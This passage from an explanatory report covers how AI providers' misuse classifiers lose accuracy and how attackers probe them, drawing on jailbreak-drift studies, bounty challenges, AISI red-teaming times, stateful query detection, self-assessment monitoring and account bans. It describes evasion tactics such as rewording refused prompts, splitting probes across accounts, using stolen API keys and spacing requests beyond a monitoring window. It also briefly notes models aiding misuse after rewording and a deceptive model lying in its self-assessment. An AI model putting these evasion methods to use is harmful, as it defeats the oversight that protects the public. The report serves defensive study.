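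- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. Help with getting malware past antivirus software also belongs here.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security. The classifiers should block these too, because the model can't tell whether the user has permission.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic considers these mostly defensive but blocks a large share of them as part of its safety margin.
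- Benign uses, such as debugging and fixing known security flaws. The classifiers should allow these but sometimes flag them by mistake.

Like Anthropic's shorter list of topics, this one can explain a refusal to an honest user without revealing where the classifiers go wrong.

Providers also change what their classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, so a competitor's new release could make a forbidden request acceptable. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided to allow searches for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but still block them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. If an outsider sent the same requests in June and September and more got through the second time, the classifier might still be working as intended. Anyone measuring decay therefore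 has to check whether the provider changed its policy between tests.

Anthropic discloses less about the classifiers it actually runs. Its published safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal one, which has more proprietary information, more unfinished analysis and details that could help attackers. Anthropic also warns in the published report that the classifiers in use were smaller than the ones people attacked in a public challenge, and that it was aiming for fewer false alarms. Both differences could make the real system easier to get past than the published results suggest.

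In the table below, a dash marks an open point, not a known secret.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public | Public |
| Covered harms | Topics public, with a detailed list for cybersecurity | Public in outline: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | – |
| Method | Public in detail, though the systems in use may differ | Public in outline | Research on probes public |
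| Rules | Described with examples; full working text withheld | – | – |
| Thresholds | Some test settings public; working thresholds withheld | – | – |
| Training data | Method of producing it public; data withheld | – | – |
| Verdicts shown to users | Blocks and switches to another model shown; internal flags not shown | – | – |

Anthropic publishes some effects of its thresholds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives an upper limit of 5% of sessions. Customers can use this figure to estimate roughly how often to expect trouble, but an attacker can learn almost nothing from it about a particular request.

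### Visible blocks and silent flags

A user who sees a block learns that a classifier has flagged the exchange. According to Anthropic, the response depends on the product. Its apps also show which model answers instead. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal and a category for the reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

Telling users which category of classifier was triggered probably helps honest users more than attackers, because a developer whose ordinary program keeps failing may not know that a biology classifier is responsible, while someone asking for malware already knows that the request concerns cybersecurity.

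A silent flag gives the user no such information, and the cascade produces many of them. In the version without probes, about 10% of real traffic went to the second classifier, which on its own would flag about 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. If that rate roughly holds for real traffic, about 99 in every 100 exchanges that the first classifier flagged went ahead normally, and their users couldn't tell that anything had looked suspicious. An attacker sees only the combined result and can't tell which classifier a failed request almost got past.

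Users may be able to detect some silent flags. If OpenAI's system pauses an answer for long enough, a user might notice the delay even when the answer then continues. Offline monitoring causes no such delay because it happens after the conversation. The user might learn of a flag only if the company acts on it, for instance by closing the account.

Anthropic's abandoned safeguard for frontier AI development changed the answer without telling the user. According to the original text reproduced by Willison, the system could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic replaced it with a version that visibly switches to an Opus model.

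The two kinds of secrecy affect innocent people differently. If offline monitoring wrongly flags the chemistry student, the student still gets a good answer, and a reviewer can dismiss the flag. With a hidden downgrade, the student would get a bad answer and have no reason to look for a better one elsewhere.

Silent flags are therefore the easier way to keep verdicts from attackers, but on their own they don't stop anyone. A reviewer who finds the flag may cut off a person who needs dozens of answers after the first few, but will be too late to stop someone who needs only one.

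## How fast misuse classifiers lose accuracy

Some jailbreaks get past every check that runs during a conversation. Researchers can test whether more get through as a classifier ages by running an unchanged classifier on later jailbreaks. As with malware, this mostly measures drift. They can also measure adaptive evasion by paying people to defeat a current classifier and recording how long it takes.

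### A detector trained on one month of 2023

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

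A small language model was trained to recognise jailbreaks using the first month's prompts, then left unchanged. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That is about a 27-fold increase, but the model still caught almost 19 jailbreaks in 20. Haque and colleagues' best Android classifier missed half the malware dating from one to three years after its training data, though the two tests differ too much to directly compare how fast the classifiers lost accuracy.

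Over the nine months, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks on average. A steady rise from 0.2% to 5.5% would give an average of about 2.9%, so most of the rise may have come early. But the average is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so the rise could also have been steady.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week without new human labels. They used the current version to label the week's prompts, then trained the next version on those labels, treating them as correct. This cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as with human labels.

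The detector's own verdicts label its training data, so any jailbreak it misses is labelled harmless. The method still works if new jailbreaks are mostly old ones with small changes. Suppose a jailbreak contains five telltale phrases, and next month's version keeps four of them and adds a new one. The detector flags this version because of the four old phrases, and retraining adds the new phrase to those it detects. After several months of this, it may flag a jailbreak that contains none of the original five.

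The detector needs a good start and frequent retraining to keep up:

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | False alarm rate | Missed, never retrained | Missed, own labels | Missed, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

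In the last row, retraining the classifier on its own labels did not improve it, and such retraining can make a classifier worse. When Piet and colleagues retrained only the final part of the model to save computing power, its miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 3.6% to 4.4%.

### Why this measures drift and not probing

The jailbreaks are old, and Piet and colleagues had to estimate how popular each one was. They reconstructed the votes from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who pick those gaining votes fastest. But votes on a website are only a rough guide to what people sent to chatbots.

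The roughly 3,000 examples from JailbreakChat also come from only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each combined with different harmful questions. The dataset has around 390 jailbreak examples a month, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 21 misses, which could all be copies of one or two jailbreaks. A single popular jailbreak could change the miss rate a lot.

More importantly, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to get past chatbots' safety training instead, so the result measures drift, as the malware tests did.

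An average miss rate also understates the risk from an attacker who can try several jailbreaks. If the detector missed each one independently with a probability of 5.5%, an attacker who tried 20 different ones would have about a 68% chance of getting at least one past it. Even then, the AI model might still refuse to answer.

### Attacks unlike the known ones

Retraining a detector on its own labels helps only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two types of automated attack missing from their dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. Further retraining on its own labels would probably not fix this, because the detector would label most of these attacks as harmless.

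To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests a prompt's effect on the model. If the model's answer seems harmful, the monitor replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the two types, respectively. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of the successful ones at a 1% false alarm rate, but its performance didn't decline over the ten months.

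A provider would also like to know when attackers have switched to an unfamiliar method, even if it can't yet recognise each attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that looks at a series of attack prompts instead of judging each one alone. The paper defines a "source" as one attack method used on one model.

Their test, Persist-3, uses the model's activations to measure how far each new prompt is from the usual prompts of every known source. For a source with *n* example prompts, it calculates

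*p* = (1 + number of examples at least as far away) / (*n* + 1)

With 99 examples, of which four are at least as far away as the new prompt, *p* is 5/100, or 0.05. A small *p* suggests that the prompt didn't come from that source. Persist-3 turns *p* into a score, −ln *p*, which is about 3.0 for a *p* of 0.05 and 4.6 for 0.01. For each known source, it averages the scores over the last ten prompts, and then it keeps the lowest average. If the averages are 3.0 for one source and 0.8 for another, it keeps 0.8, because the prompts fit the second source fairly well. It raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

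Each of Persist-3's decisions therefore depends on only the last 12 prompts, so an attacker's earlier method soon stops affecting them. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unfamiliar sources. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole series detected 64.8%, but old evidence can keep influencing its decisions after the attacker changes methods. When Qian and colleagues added each version to two existing jailbreak defences, the combinations flagged 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

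Even the better version missed about a third of unfamiliar sources. Persist-3 also needs a run of attacks from the same source, and an attacker may not produce that run if they want only one answer or spread requests over many accounts. Persist-3 looks more useful for noticing that a new method has become common than for stopping the first person who uses it.

### Paying people to defeat the first version

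Anthropic's first large red-teaming programme lasted two months and tested a prototype of its 2025 classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimates that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail in an unrestricted model's answer. The top reward was $15,000.

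Nobody succeeded, though nine of the 113 reports Anthropic received answered more than six questions by this standard. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unrestricted model gave, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all their reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. It estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so its headline figure of over 3,000 hours is conservative.

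Anthropic used the best participant's result to illustrate what partial protection might be worth. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This is probably too optimistic, because an attacker can retry, and some steps may need only a vague answer. But it shows why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get the attacker through every step.

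The prototype had an unfair advantage because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A classifier that blocks so much is hard to get past, but no company could offer it to customers.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a bug kept sending text to the user for a short while afterwards. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed the bug.

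### A week of public attacks

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model protected by classifiers to the public for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers while it ran. Anthropic reports that 339 participants got past at least one question and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

No participant answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

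This is the closest thing to a measurement of how long a fixed misuse classifier lasts under deliberate attack. The classifiers lasted less than a week, but that time depends heavily on how many people were attacking them. Participants spent an average of about 11 hours each, and with a tenth as many participants, the classifiers might have lasted for months. Anthropic also announced its prizes on the third day, so some of the effort may have come late.

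An automated grader made the participants' task easier than a real attacker's by telling them whether each answer was detailed enough to count. Someone trying to build a weapon would have to judge the answer without expert knowledge or test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also says that it could normally investigate users who kept setting off the classifiers, and update the classifiers once it discovered a weakness.

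These results don't show that the classifiers had become easier to beat, even though they withstood two months of attacks and were then beaten within a week. The questions and participants were different, and attackers can go a long time without finding a rare jailbreak. If they found a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, there would be about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

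### Testing the next generation

Anthropic built the second version to fix weaknesses that further red teaming had exposed in the first. Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, including a rebuilt version of the first. They asked participants to get answers to eight questions and called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it produced more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

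| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cascade without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

Four jailbreaks against the rebuilt first version answered all eight questions, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that answered all eight. They found its one high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours.

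The trend looks encouraging, but it rests on few jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the rebuilt first version, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence that the final system beats the exchange classifier is even weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two designs.

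A bounty programme can miss weaknesses that other attackers would find. No participant got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade without probes, but expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system is therefore limited evidence that such experts could not find one.

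### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards from several companies and records how long its experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. On the later model, they took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack.

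AISI counts only the hours its own experts took to succeed, while the thousands of hours in Anthropic's programmes include everybody's time, even that of people who never got close. The 27 hours that participants needed to find each universal jailbreak for the rebuilt first version are a better comparison.

The UK government called the change between the two models a "roughly 40-fold improvement". But the figure comes from only two models, which AISI doesn't name, so they may come from different companies. Biological misuse is also among the best-defended topics. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that defeating the safeguards for biological misuse took AISI about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

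AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It also found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort the company puts into its defences, so safeguards won't necessarily improve as models become more capable.

In 2026 AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would help with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. AISI had previously found topics other than biology much easier to attack, so six hours may be a sign that cybersecurity safeguards have improved, but it doesn't count as a third point on the biology trend.

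Attackers' tools are improving too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that can generate universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team using software to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed model until its safeguards failed. An expert may therefore be able to make many more attempts per hour than in 2024. If so, the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours understates how much the defences improved, and a future fall in hours wouldn't necessarily mean the defences had weakened.

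The published times suggest that safeguards are getting stronger, at least for the best-defended companies and topics. They don't show that any system can withstand a determined expert for more than a few days of work.

### One version and a maintained line

These results come from companies that keep replacing their safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

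That large improvement comes from training the model itself to refuse, so it doesn't show how much the separate classifiers improved. Part of it may also be due to which attacks OpenAI tested. OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This is useful because attackers will try old jailbreaks on a new model, but it can't show how quickly they will find new ones.

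Old methods can beat neglected safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four leading models with several hundred thousand prompts that combined known jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker about $58, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an estimate of about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

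FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its automated method would cost more than $14,000. It tested only a sample of known techniques, and for some models a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the automated method did. In this test, known techniques remained effective against some companies' models after other companies had learned to stop them. That doesn't show that Grok's or Gemini's safeguards had decayed, since they may never have resisted these attacks.

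A company that keeps replacing its misuse classifier can strengthen its protection over time even though every version weakens after release. Suppose an expert needs 10 hours to beat a new classifier in January but only two hours by June, because attackers have shared what they learned. The company then releases a replacement that takes 20 hours to beat. Tests run only at each release would show the time doubling from 10 hours to 20, and would miss the drop to two hours in between.

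Most published times come from tests around a model's release, so they could show steady improvement in either case. To measure how a single version decays, a company would have to keep it running unchanged and have equally skilled people attack it again months later, with access to everything attackers had learned since. Anthropic's public challenge kept the classifiers fixed, but only for a week.

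## How providers notice probing and repair their classifiers

Outside a public challenge, Anthropic wouldn't leave a classifier unchanged while hundreds of people attacked it, and it could watch the attacks. A malware author can test files on a private copy of a desktop scanner without the antivirus company finding out. Because nobody outside the provider has a copy of its misuse classifier, an attacker has to test each request by sending it to the provider's servers from an account, and the provider can keep the request and review it later.

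Suppose someone asks for help with a nerve agent, is refused, and sends 40 reworded versions in one evening, and the last one gets past the classifier. The provider now has 40 failed attempts, which make the person's aim fairly clear, and one successful attempt, which is the training example its classifier lacked. The provider can close the account, look for related ones and retrain the classifier. An antivirus company whose product was probed this way would have nothing to work with until the finished malware reached a customer.

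A repair to a classifier also takes effect for every user at once, because the classifier runs on the provider's server. An antivirus vendor has to deliver each new signature to every customer's computer, and a delivery can fail to arrive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a Russian espionage group whose malware stopped security updates on victims' machines to keep new signatures out. An attacker can't block an update to a provider's classifier this way.

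### Looking for the search instead of the attack

Researchers first automated this kind of monitoring for image classifiers. Changes to a picture that a person would barely notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers usually finds such changes by trial and error, sending thousands of nearly identical pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a "stateful" detector, which stores each account's past queries and looks for similar ones.

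It converts each picture *q* into a list of numbers, *E*(*q*), so that similar pictures get similar numbers. It then finds the *k* most similar earlier pictures from the same account and averages their distances from the new one:

*d* = (‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*q*₁)‖ + … + ‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*q*ₖ)‖) / *k*

A small *d* suggests an attack. Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 0.5. A customer sorting holiday photos might have distances of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, which average 1.4. Somebody making tiny changes to one photo might have distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. These average 0.2, which is below the threshold and raises an alarm.

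Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, though they accept that a real service might need a lower rate. A rate of 0.1% is too high if a single flag closes an account. If the errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

They measure the cost of an attack by the number of accounts it uses up. Each time the service detects an attack, it cancels the account, and the attacker has to open another, perhaps with a new phone number or payment card. If accounts cost $4 each, an attack that sets off 50 alarms before it succeeds would cost $200. They also suggest that the service sometimes wait for a random number of further queries before cancelling the account, so that the attacker can't tell which query set off the alarm.

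*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that this often failed to stop attackers with many accounts. The 2019 detector cleared its history after each alarm, so an attacker could continue for a while before the next one. It flagged less than 2% of the queries in an attack, and attackers who persisted succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight instead computes several hashes from parts of each picture, compares them with the hashes of earlier queries and rejects every query that matches. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, whereas they needed thousands to succeed, and it reduced the success rate of persistent attackers to zero. It was tested on the attacks available in 2020, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against newer ones.

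Neither detector can notice an attack that someone prepared entirely on a different model, because the provider receives only the finished picture and none of the trial and error.

Both teams also worked only with pictures, and Li and colleagues left language to future work. Honest users rarely send near-duplicate pictures, but they often send near-duplicate text. A shop's chatbot may send the same page of instructions with every customer's question, and ordinary users rephrase a question when they don't like the answer. Meanwhile, two jailbreaks with the same purpose may share hardly any words. Persist-3, which checks a run of prompts for an unfamiliar attack method, is fairly close to the older idea, but Anthropic's newer monitoring looks for a harmful purpose rather than similar wording.

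### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess conversations for misuse immediately after answering. The system adds a short instruction after each response, and Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The user sees none of this, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

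Self-assessment uses little compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to reread the conversation. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute for running the model. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7%.

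On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a model given detailed instructions, and Zhang and colleagues treat its verdicts as correct. A harmful conversation that both miss therefore doesn't count as a miss. Similarly, malware that every antivirus product misses ends up labeled harmless in researchers' collections.

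At that false alarm rate, most flags will be wrong because harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of flags will be correct.

Anthropic gets around this by looking at many flags together. 凤凰网 reports that every night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to the safety team. An account with 100 harmless conversations a day would get one false flag a day on average. If the errors were independent, its chance of getting ten in a day would be less than one in ten million. In practice, they won't be independent, because a poison-control centre, for example, will set off the same false alarm repeatedly. But a reviewer can recognise the centre and discount its flags from then on.

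Anthropic can also tell Claude about such exceptions in advance. For example, an administrator can note in the assessment instruction that a customer is authorised to look for flaws in a particular open-source program. Claude then accepts work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else.

### What self-assessment found

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that it found over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer whose software connected to Claude through its API. Anthropic reported the customer to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. In September 2026, self-assessment led Anthropic to a gang that was using Claude to write scripts for investment scams in which the scammer first wins the victim's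 trust. Self-assessment also flagged attempts to copy Claude's reasoning into other models, and cases in which Claude had done things its user hadn't authorised.

One customer's 100,000 violating requests had all reached Anthropic's servers, but the other methods hadn't flagged them. Access to all the traffic helps little until something checks it for the right kind of harm, and a company can check much more of it when each check costs almost nothing.

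Self-assessment may also cope better with unfamiliar harms than a classifier trained on a fixed list. In one experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and detection of the missing category barely fell, staying above 80% for fraud. Detection also improved greatly with model size, from about 16% of violations for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, both at a 1% false alarm rate. If that pattern continues, the detector should improve with each new model, without anyone collecting new attacks. But detecting unfamiliar harms is a test of drift rather than evasion, since people who commit a new kind of fraud aren't necessarily trying to fool the classifier.

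Self-assessment worked less well against deliberate attackers. When Anthropic tested it as a live filter, it cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that live blocks let attackers probe for a request that gets through. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment only for silent flags, which come too late to stop the first harmful answer.

Claude also learned to make these assessments by imitating a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it probably shares that model's blind spots. A model that deliberately deceived its users could lie in its assessment too.

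### What real attackers did

Anthropic's September threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that the more capable attackers "continuously test our safeguards". The cases suggest that much of this testing is simple.

In one case, a user linked to Chinese security services asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but the user tried a different prompt and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. In a related case, Claude helped across many sessions and no safeguard triggered, so the user had nothing to get around.

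In a similar case, Claude refused when two Iranian surveillance units openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. A request to build a browser extension that collects data from social networks can look like ordinary programming, so a classifier that judges requests one at a time may miss it even if the classifier's rule stays secret. A reviewer who reads the account's whole history is more likely to catch it.

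The most systematic testing in the report targeted antivirus products. The Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents rebuilt the malware and repeated the check until no product detected it. Scan4You's customers followed the same cycle, but a person had to make the changes each time. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, a capable attacker can now get past new detections faster than defenders can write them.

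The group used Claude for some of this work, so a failure of Anthropic's safeguards helped make antivirus signatures less effective. All but one of the misuse cases in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards, appear in none of the other cases. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it detected, and Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

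### Closing accounts

Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. About 35,000 users appealed and about 1,000 succeeded, which is 3% of appeals and 0.15% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.15%, because many wrongly banned users may not have appealed.

Most bans have little to do with skilled attackers. A ban can still help a provider repair its detector, as well as removing one attacker. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules, and used the findings to update its classifiers and extend its probes to more kinds of high-risk behaviour.

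A ban is more effective if the provider can find the attacker's other accounts. Anthropic traced a second group of accounts to one Chinese surveillance contractor because they shared infrastructure with the first. It also banned 16 accounts belonging to the two Iranian units. Those accounts had violated the limits on where people may use Claude, among other rules, so the country restriction evidently hadn't kept them out.

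Chen and colleagues' calculation also applies to bans, which cost the attacker about as much as a new account. Identity checks raise that price, but criminals have learned to get past them in bulk. The threat report describes a group that automated the creation of verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and kept them for later use. Such a group could probably get past an AI provider's checks too. Vetting organisations by hand, as Anthropic does for Mythos, is much harder to defeat with automation, but no company could do it for hundreds of millions of users.

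### Repairing a classifier from one example

After noticing a new jailbreak, the provider has to train the classifier to stop it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how few examples this takes. They took one example of each jailbreak method, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained a classifier on the results. The best version made attacks of the same type more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and a less familiar set of attacks more than 15 times less likely. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would then work at most 0.2% of the time in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

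Rapid response is a large improvement on writing one signature per variant, because the generated examples cover variants that nobody has sent yet. Unlike weekly retraining on a detector's own labels, it can also learn from a jailbreak the detector missed completely, because someone has already confirmed that the example is a jailbreak.

But somebody has to notice that example first. Peng and colleagues' figures are best read as a measure of how well a provider can stop a known jailbreak from spreading. They don't measure how long an attacker would then need to find a different method.

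Rapid response has since become one of Anthropic's safeguards, listed in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) alongside offline monitoring, access controls and threat intelligence. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. However, Anthropic warned in 2025 that the overall effectiveness of its safeguards might change as attackers and defenders adapted to each other.

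Providers still use signatures too. Anthropic compares uploaded images with hashes of known child-abuse images, much as an antivirus scanner compares files with hashes of known malware. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Hash matches led to 12,614 of them, and 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Exact matching remains useful as long as people keep sending the same files.

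### Customers who don't want their data kept

Providers can review old requests only if they keep them, and some customers don't allow that. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or Claude's answers. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider can't go back and connect a harmless-looking question from Monday with another from Thursday.

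This matters most for long attacks. One group in the threat report targeted roughly 50 organisations. It used a lead AI agent that assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Each task might have looked harmless on its own.

To address this problem, Anthropic first required these customers to accept 30-day retention if they wanted to use Fable 5, and many objected. In September 2026 it announced a compromise designed with more than 100 customers (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic temporarily gave up the ability to review their past traffic. OpenAI had announced a similar plan, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable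 5.1*).

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or those of the cloud company in some versions, search recent traffic for patterns of misuse across many requests. When they find one, they send the customer's security team a "Safety Case" that contains neither the requests nor the answers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train its models or classifiers.

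The system therefore restores the ability to detect misuse, but only partly restores Anthropic's ability to repair its classifiers. If an attacker finds a new jailbreak while using a bank's account, the bank may learn that something is wrong and stop the attack. But Anthropic can't add the successful request to its training data, so the same jailbreak may still work elsewhere until it appears in traffic that Anthropic can read.

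Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the danger is a rogue employee, a stolen password or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. It makes much less sense if the customer is the attacker, because a Safety Case would then give the attacker a verdict that the provider would normally hide. This risk depends a good deal on which organisations Anthropic accepts.

The length of the monitoring period also matters. As of September, Anthropic hadn't said how far back the automated systems look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that an attacker might hide by spacing out their activity. If the period were seven days, someone who sent one suspicious request every eight days would never have two in the same period. Keeping the length secret makes this harder to plan, but a patient attacker can wait longer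 between requests.

### Stolen keys and shared discoveries

A provider can link a request to the account that pays for it, but someone else may have sent it. Customers' software identifies itself with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who has it. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. A separate group used one stolen key for about three weeks.

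Closing an account because an attacker is using its stolen key harms the account's owner, and the attacker moves on to another key. Identity checks don't help either, since the owner has already passed them. The provider has to notice a change in how the account is used, such as a shop that normally asks Claude about deliveries starting to ask about other companies' networks. If the customer has a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store its data, the provider may have no record of normal use for comparison.

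Attackers can also divide their probing among many accounts and share the results. Each attacker then learns from everyone's verdicts, as in Geary and Gouk's simulation, but the provider may see only a few odd requests per account. If a review starts when an account gets five serious flags in a day, 200 people could each make one flagged attempt a day without triggering a review. The provider can catch them only by linking the accounts, and people who met on a forum may share no infrastructure. Even if it never identifies the attackers, the provider can still repair the classifier if it finds the successful jailbreak.

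### Models without a hidden classifier

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests but can't see what people ask or keep a classifier between them and the model. Users have no account that could be closed, and they can try as many requests as they like in private, just as a malware author can test malware against a desktop scanner.

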